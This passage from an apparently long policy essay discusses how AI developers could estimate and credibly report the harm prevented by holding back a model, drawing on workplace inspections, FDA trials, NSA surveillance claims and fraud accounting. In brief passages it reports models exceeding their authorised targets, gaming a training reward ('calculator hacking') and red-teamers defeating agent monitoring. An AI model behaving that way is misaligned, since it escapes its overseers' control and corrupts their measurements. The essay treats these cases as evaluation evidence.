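| Threshold | Cases just over the line for review and cases just under it | Nobody manipulates scores near the line | For customers' apps, but not for models |
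| Other companies' systems | A held system and a similar one that another company released | The two have similar faults, users and safeguards | Sometimes, if the other company shares its data |
| Version tests | The held version and the version released later | Systems behave in use as they do in tests | Yes, after almost any hold |

### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that were eligible but not selected. Each unselected firm came from the same industry and region as a selected one and, where possible, had a similar number of employees.

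Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The researchers could estimate how many injuries the inspections prevented, even though nobody can identify which workers avoided injury because of them.

Random choice matters because, as Levine (2012) explained to a congressional subcommittee, inspectors usually go where there has been trouble, such as an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore often have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. But injuries also tend to fall after a sudden spike whether or not an inspector visits, which can make inspections look more useful than they are. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that studies of inspections without random assignment can be highly inaccurate, even after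 statistical adjustments. AI reviewers face the same difficulties, since they look hardest at the most worrying models, and a model that does unusually badly in one round of tests may do better in the next by chance.

Inspectors also make firms keep fuller injury records, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even when actual injuries fall. The researchers therefore used workers' compensation claims instead. A developer comparing closely monitored agents with others needs a similar outside measure, such as customers' complaints. Otherwise, closer monitoring will seem to cause misbehaviour because it detects more of it.

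Putting a dollar value on the result takes more assumptions. The firms' compensation costs averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction saves about $33,000 over five years. Levine estimated that an inspection saves employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000, assuming that each dollar of claims comes with another $2 to $5 of indirect costs, such as lost production. The experiment supports only the $33,000. The rest, at least two-thirds of the estimate, depends on that ratio, which comes from an insurer's survey of business executives.

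The evidence on how inspections affected firms' employment and sales is less precise. Employment rose slightly more at inspected firms, and the 95% range for the effect runs from −0.5% to +5.8%, which makes large job losses unlikely. For sales, the range is −8.4% to +8.8%, so inspections might have reduced sales by several percent without the study detecting it.

A frontier developer releases too few models to repeat this experiment with whole models. It could randomise something smaller, such as which half of its customers' accounts get a new safeguard. If 1 account in 10,000 leaks private data each month and the safeguard halves that rate, a company with a million accounts in each group would expect 100 leaks a month without the safeguard and 50 with it. With 10,000 accounts in each group, it would expect one leak or none in either, too few to show whether the safeguard works. The company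 would also need a good reason to leave half its customers without the safeguard. Not yet knowing whether it works would be a good reason, as would being unable to inspect everybody in Cal/OSHA's case.

### Staged release

If a company releases a system to some customers first, their outcomes can be used to estimate the benefits and harms that the others are missing. In an invented example, incidents rise from 50 to 80 per 100,000 people among early users and from 40 to 55 among those still waiting. Without the system, the early group's rate would probably have risen by 15 too, which leaves 15 incidents per 100,000 caused by the system. At that rate, if 9 million people were waiting, the wait spared them about 1,350 incidents.

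That figure assumes early users are like everyone else. Early users are often keener and more skilled, and may give the system harder tasks or notice its mistakes sooner. If the company chose early users at random, it would have a proper experiment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a short staged release. The model went to "a limited set of organizations" on launch day and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days may be enough to find a common fault, but they are too short to reveal a harm that takes weeks to notice.

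Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Oracle's Gambit* that Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave Mozilla time to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model. That was roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Anthropic's previous model. The number of repairs doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, because criminals might never have found most of the flaws. A better estimate would compare later attacks on Firefox with attacks on similar software whose makers had no early access.

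Landolt and colleagues instead use a mathematical model, in which attacks are 23% less frequent if defenders get Mythos Preview first than if everyone gets it at once. Defenders in the model have to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and wait for people to install it, while attackers need only a working attack. Giving both sides better AI at the same time therefore barely helps the defenders.

But five AI personas, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, used benchmark results and other documents to estimate how fast each side works. Nobody observed these speeds. All five personas ran on GPT-5.1 and could easily share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. The model's recommended 24-week head start also depends on a cost of delay that the researchers chose. The 23% follows from these assumptions, so it would be a mistake to report it as the number of attacks Anthropic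 prevented.

### Cases near a threshold

Many reviews begin when a score reaches a threshold, and cases just above and just below it are often nearly identical. Suppose a developer scores its customers' apps for risk from 0 to 100 and sends those scoring 70 or more to a human reviewer. If 40 of the 1,000 apps scoring 68 or 69 later cause an incident, but only 20 of the 1,000 scoring 70 or 71 do, the reviews probably prevented about 20 incidents.

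The comparison fails if customers learn the cutoff and adjust risky apps to score 69. It also provides little evidence about apps scoring 95, where a review might prevent far more harm or find faults that nobody can repair.

There are too few cases to estimate prevented harm by comparing whole models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company significantly strengthened its protections. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model below the threshold would not separate the effect of those protections from the effect of the model's much greater capability.

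### Similar systems from other companies

Births in countries where thalidomide was on sale showed the harm that approving it could have done in America. A developer holding back a model for safety review could learn from a rival's release in the same way. If the rival's model leaks private data 30 times in 10 million sessions, and people would have used the held model for 5 million sessions, a rough estimate is 15 leaks prevented. If tests show that the held model leaks twice as often as the rival's, the estimate rises to 30.

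The calculation works only if the companies have similar users and safeguards and count leaks in the same way. The rival also has little reason to share the data.

The more similar a rival's model is to the held model, the better its record shows what the held model would have done, but the more easily people can switch to it and cause the harm anyway. The thalidomide comparison avoided this problem because most Americans could not simply buy the drug in Germany. An AI system that launches in one country months before another would allow a similar comparison.

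### Testing the held version against its replacement

A developer can nearly always run the held version and its replacement through the same tests. OpenAI already publishes such comparisons for models it has released. After the Hugging Face break-in, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it was told to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, and GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

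The 48% comes from situations designed to tempt a model, so multiplying it by the number of tasks customers gave Sol would not give a valid estimate. The Codex tasks are closer to ordinary work, but "half as many" could mean 500 flags instead of 1,000, or 2 instead of 4.

The useful comparison for the hold on GPT-6.1 Astra is between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra, but the main findings Mowshowitz lists from the GPT-6.2 system card compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra.

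*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at OpenAI that could help estimate prevented harm. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the researchers grade its real conversations in the same way to see how accurately the simulation predicted its misbehaviour.

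The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues think this was mainly because the simulation did not reproduce the model's tools well enough, which is a serious weakness for testing agents.

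A company could run this simulation on a held model. If the simulation predicts 60 serious errors per 100,000 conversations for the held version and the repaired version makes 20, the hold prevents 4,000 errors over 10 million conversations. If the held version's true rate is half the forecast, the hold prevents 1,000, and if it is double, 10,000. The company can measure the repaired version's error rate after release, but it can judge the forecast for the held version only by how accurate its forecasts were for models it did release, and a model bad enough to hold may be unlike them.

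How much harm a repair prevents also depends on the other safeguards. The repair OpenAI made after SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra matters only for requests that get past the separate screening software. If that software stops 99 of every 100 dangerous requests, the repair reduces the share that succeed by less than one percentage point.

### An estimate for a single hold

Whichever method supplies the evidence, a company that wants a figure for one hold has to combine several estimates:

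prevented harm = (chance of harm without the hold − chance with it) × size of harm × share not caused anyway by a rival's system

Take the hold that costs a developer $168 million in lost sales. Its reviewers think the model has a 4% chance of causing a $2 billion accident as it stands, and that repairs will reduce this to 1%. They also expect that 30% of the harm would happen anyway through a rival's system, which leaves 0.7:

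(0.04 − 0.01) × $2 billion × 0.7 = $42 million

The hold costs four times as much as the harm it is expected to prevent, so on these figures it is not worth its cost. It would break even if the accident's harm were $8 billion, because 0.03 × $8 billion × 0.7 is $168 million, the cost of the hold. If the harm stays at $2 billion, the hold would have to reduce the chance of the accident by 12 percentage points to break even.

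The $42 million of prevented harm is an average across holds like this one. Among 100 such holds, about two would each prevent a $2 billion accident and the others would prevent nothing.

The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Original example | $42 million |
| The chance without the hold is 10% | $126 million |
| Repairs reduce the chance only to 3% | $14 million |
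| The accident would do $20 billion of harm | $420 million |
| A rival's system would cause 90% of the harm anyway | $6 million |

Only the larger accident justifies the hold. Tests and near misses can provide some evidence about the chances of an accident, but reviewers may have to guess the size of one unlike any before it. Reviewers should examine the delay cost just as closely. If it is $84 million after subtracting running costs, the hold breaks even at a $4 billion accident. A regulator would also have to count what the public loses by waiting.

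### Choosing a threshold by weighing both errors

A company that reviews many systems may want to set a pass mark in advance. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, show how to do this for drug trials. A useless drug can do well in a trial by chance, and a good drug can do badly. The standard threshold allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. Lowering it keeps out more useless drugs but, unless the trial gets bigger, also rejects more good ones. Isakov and colleagues look for the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

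expected cost = (chance the drug is useless × chance of approving it if so × cost of that mistake) + (chance the drug works × chance of rejecting it if so × cost of that mistake)

They base the relative costs of the two mistakes on data about the burden of each disease in the United States.

Hypothetical trials of 100 useless drugs and 100 good ones show why the disease matters. Each good drug's true benefit is twice the standard error, which measures how much results vary by chance.

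| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Good drugs rejected | Cost if rejecting a good drug is 10 times as bad | Cost if it is a fifth as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 | 48 | 486 | 12 |
| 27.9% | 28 | 8 | 107 | 29 |

Each useless drug approved counts as a loss of 1. For a deadly disease, rejecting a good drug is much worse than approving a useless one, so the looser threshold is better. The stricter threshold is better for a milder disease.

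The 2015 working paper that Isakov and colleagues later published as an article calculated the best significance threshold for drug trials in 25 of the most lethal diseases. The threshold was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, an example of a terminal illness with no existing therapies, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. By these figures, the standard 2.5% is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer, so critics who think the FDA is always too cautious are only partly right.

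The answer depends on how bad each mistake is, and patients may disagree with researchers about that. Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) apply the same kind of analysis to heart-failure devices in *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*.

AI developers could also use different pass marks for different systems. An agent that can move money should meet a stricter one than a tool that suggests headlines, because wrongly releasing the agent would do more harm, and wrongly delaying it might not. When reviewers can't tell whether a system passes, more testing reduces both kinds of error but makes the delay longer.

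### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Isakov and colleagues use disease statistics to weigh the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. No comparable statistics exist for AI catastrophes, and if an estimate of prevented harm includes a catastrophe, it may account for nearly all of the total.

In the $42 million example, suppose the hold also reduces the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. With the same allowance for rivals, this adds $700 million to the expected benefit, for a total of $742 million. The hold now easily justifies its cost, and 94% of the benefit comes from the lower risk of catastrophe. But if the hold reduces that risk by only 1 in a million, the total falls to $112 million, and the hold again costs more than the harm it prevents. It breaks even at a reduction of about 1.8 in a million.

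Nobody can measure a chance of catastrophe as small as 1.8 in a million per release. By the rule of three, it would take about 1.7 million releases without a catastrophe to show that the chance is below that. Millions of tests on one model can't replace those releases, because a catastrophe also depends on what people do with the model and which other safeguards fail. Reviewers could break the catastrophe into steps, as the US nuclear regulator does with reactor accidents, but they would have little data for many of the steps.

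The allowance for rivals may be wrong too. If several companies are about to build equally dangerous systems, one company's hold might prevent only a tenth of the risk it appears to prevent. The 1 in 100,000 reduction would then add $100 million instead of $700 million, and the hold would fail the cost-benefit test.

Sometimes the total depends mainly on the largest harm reviewers include. Suppose a $1 billion harm has a 1% chance of happening, and each tenfold increase in size makes a harm five times less likely. The $1 billion harm adds $10 million to the expected loss, the $10 billion harm adds $20 million, the $100 billion harm $40 million and the $1 trillion harm $80 million. However far the list continues, the largest harm adds more than all the others combined. If each tenfold increase made a harm 20 times less likely instead, the amounts would halve at each step and the total would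 never reach $20 million. Reviewers can't tell from a few years of small accidents which pattern is right for the largest ones.

### Expected loss or a limit on risk

One response is to use the expected loss anyway. Leaving the catastrophe out treats its chance as zero, which is also a guess, and probably a worse one. The company can list the catastrophe separately and give its leaders the probability at which the decision would change. They may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 1.8 in a million than to estimate it exactly.

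But the calculation can't settle an argument between a reviewer who imagines a larger catastrophe and a product manager who imagines a cure for ageing, because each has chosen the figure that determines the result.

The alternative is to set a limit on acceptable risk, which avoids having to put a price on the catastrophe. A company might refuse to release any system with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the delay costs. If the system in the example is over the limit, the hold stands. If it is within the limit, the company compares only the ordinary harm ($42 million) with the delay cost ($168 million), and the hold fails.

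Setting a risk limit still requires estimating the chance of a catastrophe. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would allow a release with a risk of 0.9 in 100,000 and block one with a risk of 1.1 in 100,000, even though no test can tell them apart. Small risks also add up. If companies made 1,000 releases exactly at the limit, there would be about a 1% chance of at least one catastrophe.

Expected loss is a better guide than a fixed limit for harms common enough to measure, because a limit ignores the losses caused by delay. For catastrophes, I favour a fixed limit.

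 The expected loss would mostly repeat whatever chance the reviewers had put into it.

A limit is easier to apply if reviewers can test whether a model has reached it. Landolt and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set capability thresholds at which a model needs extra safeguards or must stay unreleased. Testers can check whether a model can break into a well-protected network even if they don't know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. But once a model crosses the threshold, as GPT-6 Astra did, the company still has to decide how much protection is enough, which depends on the remaining chance of harm.

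## How can a safety team report what it prevented and be believed?

A safety team looks better when its estimate of prevented harm is high, so outsiders have to judge even a careful estimate largely by who checked it and how. Intelligence agencies, drug regulators and fraud investigators had this problem long before AI developers did.

### The 54 terrorist plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that month that surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. Officials put the count at 54, and the agency's defenders soon described them as 54 disrupted plots.

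The count combined two programmes. One collected phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and the other collected the messages of foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. By the NSA's own breakdown, 42 of the 54 cases were plots, and the other 12 involved people who had given terrorists money or other support. Only 13 of the 54 had any connection with the United States.

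At Senate hearings in July and October, Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, pressed officials on how many of the cases had depended on phone records. In July the NSA's deputy director could name one that came close to depending on them. In October Alexander agreed that the 54 cases were not all plots and said that one or perhaps two had depended on the records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then studied the phone records programme, with access to classified material. Its chairman described it as an independent agency within the executive branch (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). In its January 2014 report, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation (overview reproduced in *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection*, 2014). In seven years the programme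 had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

Investigators had used phone records in 12 of the 54 cases, but mostly to confirm what they already knew. The mistake was to count every case in which surveillance played some part as one it had prevented. In December 2013, a presidential review group had rightly asked whether investigators could have obtained the same information another way. It concluded that they could have obtained it in time with ordinary court orders.

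The same board judged the other programme much more favourably. That July, the Washington Times (2014) reported on the board's review of cases under Section 702. The programme had supported an existing investigation in about 20 of them and had given investigators their first lead in about 30 more. The board was evidently willing to credit surveillance when the cases justified it, which makes its verdict on the phone records more convincing.

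Outsiders still have to trust the board's reading of secret files, and two of its five members dissented from its report (Free Government Information). One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a preventive programme should not have to show that it had already been the key to stopping an attack. Her point is fair for rare disasters, and it would have supported a claim that the phone records might be useful one day, but it does not support the NSA's claims of past successes.

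### The FDA's 22 disappointing products

In January 2017 the FDA published *22 Case Studies* to defend its practice of usually requiring large final trials before it approves a drug. The paper describes drugs, vaccines and medical devices that did well in phase 2, which typically involves a few hundred patients, and then disappointed in phase 3, which typically involves 300 to 3,000. The phase 3 trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. Two products increased the frequency of the problem they were supposed to prevent.

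One of the 22 was brivanib, a treatment for liver cancer. In one phase 2 group, tumours shrank, disappeared or stayed stable in 28 of 55 patients. A phase 3 trial then randomly assigned more than 1,100 patients to brivanib or the existing drug. The median patient on brivanib lived 9.5 months, compared with 9.9 months on the existing drug, and brivanib caused more nausea, fatigue and high blood pressure.

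These trials are much better evidence than the NSA had. They assigned patients to drugs at random, and the companies that reported the bad results had wanted good ones. The trials also showed what the products did to people while the FDA was still keeping the products off the market. An AI developer can get some of this benefit by continuing to test a model after deciding to hold it back.

But the 22 cases don't show how much harm the FDA prevented. The agency chose them "from a large pool of similar examples" and did not report how many products had looked equally promising. The 22 failures could be half of 44 such products or 1% of 2,200. The list also leaves out the products that phase 3 confirmed, and so omits the time future patients lost waiting for them. BioPharma Dive pointed out that the report appeared while several critics of the FDA's standards were rumoured candidates to lead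 the agency. An agency under that pressure has an obvious reason to publish only its good decisions.

### How Britain counts prevented fraud

British officials once had a reason not to look for fraud. Civil Service Quarterly's *Fighting fraud at home and abroad* (2020) reports that a department that found fraud could expect criticism, and that before 2013 there was no single source of evidence on how much the public sector lost to it.

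Markson (2026), in *Counter-fraud function delivers £7.5bn savings across public sector*, reports that the government's Public Sector Fraud Authority calculated savings of £7.53 billion for 2024–25, including £3.95 billion from the tax authority's fraud investigators and £2 billion from the welfare department. The total combines fraud that officials prevented with money they recovered afterwards, and recovered money is much easier to count.

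In May 2026 the authority and its Australian counterpart helped produce the International Public Sector Fraud Forum's *Fraud Prevention Savings Framework* (2026), which explains how to estimate the preventive part. Officials first estimate what fraud and error would have cost without a new control. They then estimate how much the control reduces that cost and decide how long they may count the saving.

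The framework's example is an invented subsidy for green homes that loses 10% of its payments to fraud and error, or about $117 million over five years. Paper claim forms cause 80% of the losses. Starting halfway through the second year, a digital form would stop 90% of those, or 72% of the total, saving about $62 million. The government also hires staff who can recover half of any money it wrongly pays out. They can work only on the $55 million that the digital form doesn't stop, so they would recover about half of that. If their savings were instead calculated as half of the full $117 million, or about $59 million, the two savings would add up to $121 million, which is more than all the fraud and error in the scheme.

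Under the framework, officials should therefore estimate the combined effect of several controls. An AI company would likewise count one prevented accident three times if its release reviewers, filter team and monitoring team each took credit for preventing it.

The framework also requires someone independent to approve the method, and a later review to compare the forecast with what happened. In one British grant scheme, officials reported minimal fraud and error in the first year because nobody was checking properly. New checks in the second year showed that the true level had been 55%. A year later it was 2%, and the government estimated its savings from prevention and detection at £422 million.

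Some of these estimates are based on a lot of data. The welfare department, for example, uses hundreds of thousands of earlier cases to estimate how long an overpayment would have continued if it had not been stopped. But the framework's stated aims include winning more investment for fraud prevention, and the authority that calculates the government's savings is part of the government. Nobody can confirm the total by checking whether fraud fell, because the estimates of fraud are too imprecise. The National Audit Office's *Tackling fraud and corruption against government* (2023) gives the authority's estimate of fraud and error in 2020–21 as £33.2 billion to £58.8 billion. The gap between those two figures is more than three times the savings claimed for 2024–25.

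### What AI developers publish now

AI companies publish a great deal about safety, but little of it is designed to show what a hold prevented. Their safety frameworks explain how they intend to manage the worst risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria to find out what each company has committed to do. System cards give test results, usually for a model the company is about to release, so a model that is never released may not get one.

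Risk reports are broader documents in which a company argues, with evidence, that the danger from its models is acceptably low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by the nonprofit evaluator METR.

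A later review shows that outside readers can catch weak evidence even when they accept the conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and its summary of the results counted one missing answer as a negative one.

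Anthropic's next report, in August, ran to 186 pages and included some embarrassing admissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, mentions an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other admissions, including a case in which unrestricted agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

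A long, frank report can still be incomplete. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the admission by Anthropic's chief executive that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In September, Amodei (2026) committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators continuous access much like an employee's.

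According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor of just under two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The public sentence was consistent with the private estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two that estimate was.

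The evaluators' terms have improved. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any of it, although the company removed nothing. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

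Anthropic can still remove confidential information. In November it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered. METR also disagreed with the company publicly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

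### A report on one hold

An evaluator with that kind of access could also check a company's claims about its holds, if the company recorded those claims in a checkable form. The table shows one possible format, filled in for an invented AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses.

| Entry | When the team writes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Before the decision | In 2,000 simulated payments, the agent paid more than the customer had approved 12 times (0.6%) |
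| Date of the hold | On the day | 2 March |
| Planned release | On the day | 9 March |
| Fix | Before release | Retraining and a separate spending check, after which the same tests produce 2 overpayments (0.1%) |
| Forecast | Before release | In its first million payments, the repaired agent will overpay 100 to 500 times. The held version would have overpaid 600 to 3,000 times |
| Harm avoided | Before release | $0.4 million to $2.0 million |
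| Delay cost | Before release | $1.2 million for 42 days, of which customers bear $0.3 million |
| Later evidence | After a million payments | The repaired agent overpaid 240 times. In a replay of 10,000 payments, the held version overpaid 15 times |

The team made its tests difficult, so it expects errors to be between a tenth and a half as common in ordinary use as in the tests. On that basis, the fix prevents 500 to 2,500 overpayments. The team assumes an average loss of $1,000 and expects that a rival's agent would have caused 20% of the losses anyway, which gives the range in the table. A risk of catastrophe would need a separate entry.

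The team can easily check half of the forecast by counting whether the repaired agent overpays 100 to 500 times after it goes on sale. To check the other half, the team runs the held version on copies of 10,000 real payments, without moving any money. If it overpays 15 times, that is 1,500 in a million, or 1,260 more than the repaired agent made. If the average loss is $800, the hold prevented about $0.8 million of harm, after allowing for the rival. Because 15 overpayments is a small number, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $0.4 million to $1.4 million.

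Suppose the company had defined serious harm in advance as customer losses above $500,000. The held version would have cost its customers about $1.2 million, so the hold was not wrong by that standard. But it probably cost more than it saved. If the team had finished in 28 days instead of 42, the delay would have cost $0.8 million and the hold would have roughly broken even. If the team reported only that the agent had been dangerous, that would be true, but its leaders would not learn that the review was too slow.

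The replay could also have gone against the team. If the held version had made no overpayments in 10,000 attempts, its true rate would be below about 300 in a million by the rule of three. At $800 each, the overpayments would total less than $240,000 per million attempts, and the team would have to record the hold as wrong.

The company should publish a yearly list of all its holds and wrong releases. Suppose it reviews 40 systems and holds 6. Later evidence suggests that 3 of the 6 would have done serious harm and 2 would not, while the last case remains unresolved. Of the 34 systems it released, 2 did serious harm. If the safety team reported only its successes, it would list 3 holds. The full list would also show the 2 systems it held needlessly and the 2 dangerous ones it missed. If a team reports no wrong holds for years, it probably isn't looking for them, or it is holding so few systems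 that dangerous ones are getting through.

The team should record forecasts for the systems it releases as well, so that readers can check how accurate its predictions usually are.

### Inflated counts

The NSA's 54 cases suggest that teams will inflate their counts, perhaps without anyone lying. People remember that they helped, and a total doesn't show how much they helped.

The remedy with the best evidence is to have outsiders examine the individual cases. Outside reviewers found that the phone records had arguably mattered in only one or two of the 54 plots, and they uncovered the missing survey answer in Anthropic's report. Outsiders can also attack a safeguard themselves. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new weaknesses.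 A company that claims its monitoring prevented a harm should welcome that kind of test.

Recording forecasts in advance has some support too. The researchers who simulated the use of OpenAI's models before release could measure their accuracy only because they had made predictions to compare with real conversations. The fraud framework sensibly requires someone independent to approve the method, which makes it harder to choose whichever method gives the largest saving. But the framework doesn't compare savings claims made with and without such approval, so it doesn't show how much exaggeration the rule prevents.

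### Helping attackers

A full account of why a model failed could help someone misuse the next one. Anthropic gives this as one reason for keeping some safety information private, along with commercial sensitivity. The risk depends on how much detail is published. Reporting that an agent overpaid in 12 of 2,000 tests gives a thief almost no help, but publishing the invoices that fooled it might show a thief how to do the same. A company can usually publish the count straight away and keep the invoices private until it has fixed the fault, or permanently if other systems share it.

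A safety team can also prove later that it didn't rewrite a secret forecast. When it makes the forecast, it could give a copy to an evaluator or publish a *hash*, a short code that a computer calculates from the text. The hash reveals practically nothing about the text, but changes if anybody alters a word.

The oversight board showed that a body can examine secret evidence and publish a conclusion that changes the debate. METR's November assessment was a harder case. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which has more to do with competitors than with attackers, though a faster race could be dangerous too. In its statement about the redactions, METR warns readers that they are relying on its judgement, but the statement can't replace the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential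 RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the assessment. He also supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. At the least, a report should separate what a company withholds for security from what it withholds for commercial reasons, because readers have much less reason to accept the second.

### Numbers that become targets

If a company rewards its reviewers for the harm they prevent, they have a reason to hold more models and forecast bigger accidents. Punishing them for wrong holds will lead them to let a greater number of dangerous models through. British departments had a similar problem when finding fraud brought them criticism, because the easiest way to keep a good record was not to look for it.

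Publishing wrong holds and wrong releases together should help, because a team that becomes stricter or more lenient will usually improve one number and worsen the other. An auditor could also choose cases at random, so that the team doesn't know in advance which forecasts will be checked. Neither idea has a track record in AI safety reviews. Until they do, companies would be wise to keep these figures out of decisions about bonuses and budgets. That will be hard, because safety teams will want to use the figures when they ask for money.

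### Lawyers and candour

A written forecast of harm can become evidence in court. If reviewers predict 3,000 overpayments and the company releases the agent anyway, a customer who loses money will want to see that forecast. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that companies should be liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI safety laws should not protect them. This position is reasonable, but it gives a cautious lawyer a reason to tell reviewers to write less down. The same record would help a company that acted on the warning show that it took care.

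Aviation has the best-tested remedy. The regulator can't use pilots' reports to NASA against them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. A similar law for AI could stop regulators from using a reviewer's forecast to punish the company. Regulators and any victims could still use the facts of what happened. The law would need the exception for accidents, because otherwise a company could hide a warning it ignored by filing it as a safety report.

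Some companies will disclose failures without such a law. Anthropic disclosed its eleven-month classifier gap in a public report, even though a plaintiff could quote the report. But a company that voluntarily discloses one failure can still leave out others, and only someone with access to its internal records can tell whether it did.
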